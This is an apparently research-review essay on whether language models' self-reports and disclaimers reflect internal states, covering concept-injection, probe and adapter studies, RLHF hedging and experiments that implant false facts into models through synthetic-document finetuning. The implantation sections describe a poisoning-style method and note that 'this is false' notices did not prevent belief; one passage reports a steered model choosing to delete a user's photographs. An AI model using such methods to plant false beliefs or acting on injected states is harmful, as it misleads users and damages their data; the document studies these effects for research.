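Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They listed ten labelled words in a prompt and injected a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered word or "none". Because the question asks for a position, a general tendency to say "yes" can't produce the right answer. Zou and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier answer text to read.

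With the digits 0 to 9 as labels, the results were:

| Model | Concept injected: right position | Random direction injected: right position | Nothing injected: "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 0.8% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 6.7% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 93% |

Accuracy for concepts, averaged over six sets of labels, was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates are for favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that worked best.

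Zou and colleagues then examined attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, acted as a gate. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. One or two heads in a later layer acted as a router that helped select the position.

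The researchers separated the two roles by combining the gate's outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router's outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router's run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate's run in 3% to 5%. When the gate's outputs came from a run without an injection, supplying the router with the right location did not fully restore the reports, so a model can have the information needed for a correct report and still answer "none".

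The gate also helps explain why models report some concepts better than others. In the gate heads, the main change caused by an injection was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for well-reported concepts as for poorly reported ones, but it matched the pattern these heads respond to 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a state reaches the answer seems to depend more on how well these heads detect it than on its size.

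Random directions did not produce the effect, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence against a general detector of oddness. Such a detector should respond to any large disturbance, but a random direction can be as long as a concept vector and disturb the model much less. In Llama and Gemma, the injection also took place at the output of the first layer, close to where the word enters. Putting the concept's word in the list without an injection did not produce the effect, so the models were not just picking out the odd word. However, the task only required them to locate an alteration, not to say what it was about.

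According to Singh and colleagues' summary, later work by Lederman and Mahowald found that models often detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept, and fall back on common guesses such as "apple". Such a model might correctly report that something is wrong with its answer about bixonimania but misidentify the problem.

### Alterations with nothing to name

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports that models failed even to detect alterations to their own computation. He tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He replaced, scaled or removed parts of their computation, or added noise to it, then asked the models whether anything had changed.

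His design compares each answer with three controls. In sham runs, he altered nothing. In other runs, he applied random disturbances and tried to make them change the model's output as much as the main alteration did, but the match was good for only one model. In the third control, an unaltered copy of the model answered from the visible text alone. An answer counts as evidence of access to the altered state only if it does better than all three controls.

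None of the models detected the changes to their internal states. The most precise estimate is an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The test on all eight models also averaged chance, but it had only 508 pairs, so its margin of error was much wider. The larger test's tiny advantage over chance disappears if unreadable answers count as no evidence of a change instead of being left out.

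At the altered layer, a probe on the activations distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Probes on deeper layers made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make Qwen report such alterations. With the adapter, Qwen answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The alterations in this test used directions that had not appeared in the adapter's training.

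These results don't directly contradict Lindsey's, because the models were smaller and a scaled or scrambled activation has no concept attached that a model could name. But the results do count against the idea that models in general can detect when their internal states are abnormal, because a model with that ability should have detected these alterations.

Qwen's stated confidence was an exception. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, but it tended to state lower confidence when he had altered its computation (AUROC 0.647), so the hedge carried information that the answer left out. The alteration may have lowered the stated confidence directly, without the model representing that anything had happened to it. In that case the hedge would fail Lindsey's fourth criterion, though it could still warn a reader.

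### An injected pain direction

In a second study, reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), Ferrara used states that do have names. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they processed and answered a neutral task. In a new turn, he asked what had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push, or nothing.

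Steering also changed the answers to the neutral tasks, so the model could have inferred the injected emotion from the text of those answers. Ferrara therefore asked the same question about the same conversation twice, once with the steering direction present in the activations for the task and answer, and once with the same altered text but without the direction. Any difference between the two reports must come from the internal state.

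The experiments found almost no evidence that the models could report an injected state. The two smaller models were tested on 36 combinations of model version, question wording and injection strength, and in 35 of them no report named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the state present and in 3 of 120 from the text alone. The 32B model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Across pain, sadness and fear, the injected state clearly increased vaguer reports that something had changed in only one of 108 combinations.

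Ferrara then trained adapters to report the state. He kept the text identical in every condition, so only the activations could reveal the right answer. After training on 80 tasks, the adapters identified the injected emotion on all 40 held-out tasks. Without them, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear on the same text. A probe at the last token before the report also separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available.

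The state was still present where the report began, and a few extra weights were enough to connect it to the right word. The original models evidently lacked that connection or did not use it. A state can still affect what a model does while its report stays the same. When Qwen 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction added, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

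Training may have created a new mechanism for the particular directions it included, so the adapters' perfect scores don't show that the models already had a hidden ability to introspect. When Ferrara trained reporters on some states and tested them on others, the reporters named the new states correctly in at most 6% of trials.

Tagliabue and colleagues had trained another adapter to stop Qwen from denying that it has feelings. With one wording of the question, this adapter made the 7B model report "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, compared with 0% before. But the model gave this answer whether or not Ferrara had injected anything, so removing the denial did not make its answer depend on the injected state.

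### Whether "pain" was the right answer

The models may have done poorly in the main test because "pain" was the wrong word for their state. When Ferrara had Llama complete "I feel:" under the pain direction, it produced words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but none for physical pain. The test had no suitable option for a model that would have described its state as shame. However, when models could use their own words, they did not report pain or sadness more often than with the altered text alone. The adapters also learned the label "pain" easily, though they would have learned any label that Ferrara consistently attached to that direction.

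Another possibility is that the models could report the state only while they were in it. In the main test, the direction was absent while they wrote their reports. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the direction on during both the question and the report. At about the strength used in the original pain research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

When steered at a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and, in the control, in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else. The direction had therefore affected its judgements of emotion in general, not just its reports about itself. A cautious register could similarly make a model write "I am not certain" about itself and also call other people's claims uncertain.

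The results for fear were more positive. With the fear direction applied at the higher strength, Qwen 7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of judgements about other people's text, which served as the control. Across sadness and fear, the rate in self-reports exceeded the control rate in 6 of 20 comparisons. The failure was therefore partial, and it may depend on the state as well as the model.

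Ferrara cites a study by Martorell and Bianchi in which asking a model to rate its state displaced that state. A user who asks for a confidence score from 0 to 100 may therefore get a number that describes the model's state after the question rather than before it.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

Injected states have known labels, but they don't arise from the model's own processing. Ji-An and colleagues instead used activations that a model produces when it reads ordinary sentences. They trained a probe on descriptions of right and wrong conduct and used its readings to give each sentence one of two labels. They then showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one. They took above-chance accuracy as evidence of metacognitive monitoring, the ability to track one's own internal activity.

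Singh and colleagues point out that the model could succeed by associating one label with bad conduct. For example, it can distinguish "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" from the same sentence with "hated" by their meaning, without monitoring its internal states.

They removed this clue by shuffling the original labels before training the probe. The new probe still measured a real direction in the activations, but its readings no longer matched the moral content of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell from well above chance to close to that of always choosing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also derived labels from the main patterns of variation in the activations. A simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the words predicted those labels about as well as the model did.

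In a similar test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict the strength of their own "beliefs" when a prompt contradicted a fact, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the original belief with 48% accuracy. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt had created a conflict, reached 57%.

The results with shuffled labels show that the original success did not require access to internal states, but they are weaker evidence that models lack such access. A model's activations contain a vast number of possible directions, so a few dozen examples may not be enough to identify an arbitrary one, even if the model could monitor it.

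Singh and colleagues express the requirement using mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much a reveals about b. If t is the text, h(t) the activations it produces and y the label the model has to predict, then I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) high. Ordinary activations cannot strictly meet this requirement, because the model computes them from the text and they cannot contain more information about y than the text does. In practice, the requirement must mean that no simple reading of the text predicts the label. Concept injection avoids this problem because the injected vector does not come from the text.

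The same requirement applies to hedges. To show that "I am not certain" comes from the model's own state and not from an obscure name in the question, researchers would need cases where the model's confidence differs from what the question alone suggests.

### Computation shared by a decision and a report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a way to recognise grounded reports without relying on their content. If the same part of a model causes both a decision and the description of that decision, the description is probably grounded.

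They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of fictional characters, for example by picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had a hidden weight p for each of five attributes, such as price and noise, and preferred the option with the higher score:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. If Samsa's weight for noise is −100, the noisiest machine loses 100 points and the quietest loses none. The training examples contained choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

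The model learned to follow the intended preferences before it could accurately describe its choices. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its own choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report on its choices. Over this period, the information about preferences seemed to move to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce reports may have been able to use it.

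Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters. In each pair, one adapter extended the early version of the model and gave unfaithful reports, while the other extended the later version and gave faithful ones. For each adapter, they estimated how much each component contributed to the choices and to the reports, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

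They checked this by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other task. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their full effect, so their choices and reports seem to use shared computation.

The method cannot yet be used to judge an individual model, because scores for the two groups overlap. Atkinson and colleagues do not regard a low score as strong evidence that a report is unfaithful. In the main comparison, every faithful adapter was built on the version with more training, so the extra training could explain some of the difference in scores.

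It is also debatable whether these reports are introspective. A model can answer a prompt that begins "Imagine you are Prometheus" and asks about hotels by using information about Prometheus, as a biographer could. The shared cause might be a representation of his tastes rather than of the model's own decision process.

The method therefore suits disclaimers about the world. Researchers could train an adapter on facts about an invented disease, then compare the components that produce the statement "this is not a real disorder" with those that produce the advice not to buy a detector for it. If the two sets overlapped strongly, the disclaimer would be more likely to come from a shared representation of the disease than to be a stock phrase.

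### From injected thoughts to ordinary disclaimers

In Lindsey's experiments, some models could sometimes report an injected state, but the prompt told them what to look for. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 20% of trials with nothing injected and in 42% of 50 trials with an injection. Only two of those 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Users who ask about sore eyes give even less of a cue, so a 20% success rate when the prompt tells the model what to look for cannot be assumed to hold for the hedges in ordinary answers.

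A model's failure to report an injection also does not show that its hedges are ungrounded. Little would lead a model to develop a route for reporting vectors that researchers add to its activations, but it may well have a route for reporting that a name is unfamiliar. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names could contribute to "I don't recognise bixonimania" in a model that never detects an injected thought. Equally, a verbal uncertainty direction could produce "I am not certain" without any such route.

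A direct test would vary how familiar "bixonimania" is to the model, within the range that occurs naturally, while keeping the question the same. The model would then be asked how sure it is that the disease is real, and how sure a typical doctor would be. If its hedging reflects its internal state, its answer about itself should change more than its answer about the doctor. If both answers became equally cautious, the change in familiarity would more likely have affected the model's general tone.

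In all 17,640 of Ferrara's trials without the adapter that removes denials, Qwen 32B reported that nothing had changed, whatever he had injected. If a model likewise said "I have no feelings" whatever its internal state, the denial would be ungrounded, though it could still be true. If a model learned to name the pain direction, this would show that its reports can depend on a representation of pain, but not that it feels pain, since a model also needs such a representation to understand a novel.

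A model that fails all of these tests could still write "bixonimania is not a real disorder" because it represents the disease as invented.

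## How training produces disclaimers and what it changes underneath

Pretraining text is full of disclaimers. Drug leaflets include advice to ask a doctor, law firms write that nothing on their websites is legal advice, and the publisher of the first bixonimania preprint puts the same statement about responsibility on everything it publishes. To predict such documents well, a model has to learn where these sentences usually occur. Making them depend on the model's own state would do little to improve its predictions, because a hedge in a document depends on what the author knew. If a doctor wrote in 1850 that the cause of a disease was unknown, the model should predict "unknown", even if it has learned the cause from later books.

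Disclaimers about the speaker become much more common after post-training, as Maczan's comparison of base and instruct models showed.

### Example answers, ratings and written rules

If the sample conversations used in post-training end answers about medicine with "I am not a doctor", the model learns to end such answers that way.

In a further stage, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score r that predicts the raters' choices. A common formula is:

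P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The score depends only on the text of the question and the answer. If a model writes "I am not certain whether bixonimania is real", it gets the same score whether it was undecided or would have given the same verdict every time. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026), found that the preference data used in post-training is biased against hedged text. A model trained on such data could learn to leave out "I think" without becoming any surer of its answers.

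Companies also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI trains its models towards these principles, but that its released models do not yet fully reflect them. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the headings of an earlier edition, which include "Express uncertainty" and "Provide information without giving regulated advice".

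To express uncertainty reliably, a model has to use some information about how uncertain it is. But to avoid giving regulated advice, it only has to recognise that the topic is medical or legal, and it can easily learn to attach a sentence like "I am not a doctor" to that topic. A developer can also reverse this behaviour in the next version, which may be what happened when medical disclaimers declined.

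### Invented history in classical Chinese

Chen and colleagues investigated what a model does with uncertainty when it has had no post-training at all. They trained a model with 318 million weights on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. They then measured how surprising the model found various historical statements, using perplexity:

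PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | text before it))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely ones. There were 92 prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | The emperor Taizong orders Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
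| Real event with an invented detail | Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

The model's wording did not reflect this difference. Phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trace this pattern to a polite convention in the old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer. The model seems to have learned the phrase as part of such exchanges. The rates come from seven stages of a single training run, so Chen and colleagues call the gap between them suggestive rather than definitive.

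Chen and colleagues also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, bringing the total to eight. Six of the eight assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history, but none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". They conclude that the ability to say "I don't know" does not emerge from language modelling and requires explicit training, such as RLHF.

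The study is good evidence that a model can learn a hedge as a surface pattern, but the wider conclusion goes beyond this evidence. The largest model had only 1.56 billion weights. The English hedging test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions and counted keywords, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. GPT-2 XL did hedge more often on the unfamiliar questions (4.7% versus 2.7%), though this could be chance. The Mars example is also weak, because these models only continue documents, and a number would follow those words in almost any document. Chen and colleagues did not post-train any of these models, so they could not test whether RLHF would supply the missing hedges. The bias Zhou and colleagues found suggests RLHF could also remove hedges.

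Perplexity is also a loose measure of internal knowledge. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi occurs 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for attacking the Arab Empire never occurs, so the model may have been responding partly to familiar wording. High perplexity on a prompt also doesn't show that the model has a state of unfamiliarity that it could use to write "never heard of it". Ferrando and colleagues found an unknown-name feature in a base model, which is better evidence of such a state.

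### Warnings that follow the genre

Human writing habits might also explain which topics get a warning. Farzulla (2026), in *Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models*, proposes that a model's disclaimers depend largely on whether the genre a prompt evokes usually contains them, not only on how harmful the request is. For example, financial writing is full of regulatory warnings, while crime fiction has few.

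Farzulla's working paper covers 215 answers to potentially harmful requests from nine models. Seven of the models were "abliterated", meaning someone had removed the direction in their activations that leads to refusals. Disclaimers, which included refusals, legal warnings and advice to consult a professional, appeared in 77.8% of answers about finance and fraud, 67.3% about chemistry, 50.8% about information security and 30.4% about violence. An automated safety classifier rated 98 of the 118 answers with disclaimers as unsafe, so most of the disclaimers did not replace the harmful content.

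According to Farzulla, any of these results would refute the hypothesis:

- Disclaimer rates follow independent ratings of severity more closely than they follow genre.
- The differences between genres disappear once severity is held constant.
- Abliteration removes the differences entirely.
- Putting the same request into another genre changes nothing.

Farzulla tested only abliteration. The abliterated models still added disclaimers to a smaller share of their answers about violence (26.8%) than of their answers overall (49.0%). But abliteration removes one direction and leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the remaining pattern need not come from pretraining. Farzulla did not have anyone rate the severity of the requests or measure how often disclaimers occur in the training text. He also acknowledges other explanations. Developers may have included fewer violent requests in safety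 training, or models may have learned that people who ask about violence are often novelists or historians. One model did the opposite, adding disclaimers to 80% of its answers about violence and 33.3% of the others.

Researchers could run the missing test by asking a model about bixonimania, a made-up disease, in a textbook entry, a patient's forum post and a scene from a hospital drama. If the model denied that the disease exists in the textbook entry but not in the drama, genre would explain when the denial appears. The model might still use information about the disease to produce a denial in a textbook entry on bixonimania but not in one on rubella, which is real.

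### Implanting a false fact

To find out what training changes besides the wording of answers, researchers can teach a model something false and test how it uses the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Their most successful method was synthetic document finetuning:

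1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. They had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues then measured the depth of the belief in three ways. First, to test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, to test robustness, they told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over several turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for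 the claim resembled those for true statements.

Plausible claims did well on all three measures. The model used them in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. Absurd claims held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law to physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also put the false claim in a persuasive prompt without changing the model's weights. The model used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. An ordinary truth probe still mostly classified the claim as true here too, so a probe can classify a claim as true because the model is going along with the prompt.

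They built a stricter probe for Llama 3.1 8B by training it on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts. It separated most implanted falsehoods from truths but failed on the most plausible falsehoods, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data. Even where the probe succeeded, the model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style instead.

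### Documents marked as false

In another version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also identified the false parts. The notices weakened the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false.

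When a model is asked about a document, the notice is in the text it is processing, so its activations can carry the information "this is false" to the answer. Training on the document instead changes the weights so that "450°F" becomes more probable after the words that precede it, and nothing in the procedure limits that change to texts that begin with a notice. The changed weights remain in a later conversation about baking, where the notice no longer appears. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model failed to use the notice during training or registered it and absorbed the claim anyway.

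A model could therefore recognise a disclaimer without storing what it says about the world. It could write "this document is false" while reading the document, and later tell a baker to bake a cake at 450°F. The first statement would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the weights represent the temperature for baking cakes.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of marking that did work. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false claims was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer made those claims. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role, rather than how it answers normally. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, so the conversational format seems to have mattered.

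The bixonimania preprint also contained such a notice, along with an absurd funder. In the cake experiments and similar ones, it made no clear difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. A model trained on enough documents like the preprint could therefore learn to treat bixonimania as a real disease, and still point out the joke if someone pasted the preprint into a chat.

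However, finetuning typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a belief, while the hoax began with two blog posts and two preprints. Pretraining may differ, but these figures are another reason to suspect that the earliest chatbot answers came from web search. The later press coverage was better material for teaching models that bixonimania is a hoax. Slocum and colleagues found that consistent, direct statements of a claim worked best, and that varied documents helped the model apply it elsewhere. Many news stories state directly that bixonimania is a hoax, whereas the preprint mentions it in passing and otherwise describes a disease.

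### Dropping the source and keeping the claim

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make claims in a prompt behave more like implanted ones. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated beforehand in a marked section of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that section and measured how often the model's answers acted on a fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

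When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always added a phrase like "the provided facts state that", a kind of disclaimer that attributes the claim to a source instead of vouching for it. Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to remove these attributions, giving a reward of 1 when an answer acted on the fact without naming the source and 0 otherwise. The attributions became rarer, but they point out that the model could have learned to leave out the phrase without believing the fact any more than before.

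They therefore examined its activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make a model say. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten the lens listed at the end of the marked section. The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. After training on the documents, the average was about 0.01 for both.

This could mean the trained model took the facts to be true. But training also reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may partly have weakened the model's signal for falsehood in general. The signal still carried some information after reinforcement learning, since the model more often gave up a fact under challenge if the lens had shown more words for falsehood.

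Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether training had damaged the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked whether a named thing was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and calculated:

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They matched 24 well-known fictional names and 24 newly invented ones with real names of the same kind. Hogwarts went with Eton College, for example, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average p(real) for the real names minus the average for the fictional or invented ones, so 1 is perfect:

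| Model | Separation, known fiction | Separation, invented names | Average p(real), invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| One false fact trained into the weights | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to accept facts from the prompt | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The middle row is an average over 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact. That training made the models much more likely to call unrelated invented names real, while their confidence in real things barely changed. Training on confident documents about some other falsehood could therefore lead a model to accept bixonimania as real, even if none of those documents mentioned it. The model that took its facts from the prompt lost less of the distinction between real and invented names.

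The results on known fiction show that these models did not treat every familiar name as real. But the test had no separate results for real but obscure things, so a model could still do well by calling every unfamiliar name fictional.

### Tying a phrase to a state

A disclaimer learned in training may still express or report something. A child learns to say "my tummy hurts" from adults who encourage and correct her, and she later says it because her stomach hurts. Training can likewise tie a model's phrase to an internal state, to a kind of context or to both.

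The choice of training examples affects which of these happens. Suppose developers put 100 questions to a model, check the answers and train it to write "I am not certain" wherever it was wrong. With invented numbers, the questions might divide like this:

| | Model was wrong | Model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure subject | 36 | 4 |
| Familiar subject | 6 | 54 |

A model that hedges on every obscure subject, whatever its confidence, does what the developers want in 36 + 54 = 90 of the 100 cases. Only the other 10 would train it to hedge based on something else. If the developers instead chose 25 questions for each cell, the same habit would succeed only half the time, and hedging based on the model's confidence could do much better.

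Some training seems to have made this connection. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Its statements became well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time. They stayed moderately calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. Lin and colleagues attribute this to information about uncertainty that the model already had from pretraining but did not use in its answers. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' conclusion, which is only that the connection does not form without explicit training. Ferrara's adapters are a clearer case because they could use only the activations.

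Calibration alone would not prove that a hedge is grounded, since a model might estimate a question's difficulty from its wording. But raters who check answers against the facts at least encourage hedging when the model is likely to be wrong, while raters who simply like a careful tone reward hedging whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong.

To make the sentence "this is not a real disorder" depend on whether the disorder is real, developers would need training examples in which a name's sound and familiarity do not reveal the answer. The mix of real and invented, familiar and unfamiliar names that suits a probe would also work here. Developers would also have to train and test the denial outside chat answers. In the pretending experiment, what the model learned in one role did not carry over to its normal voice, so a model that learned to deny bixonimania as a cautious assistant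 might still treat it as real when writing a discharge note.
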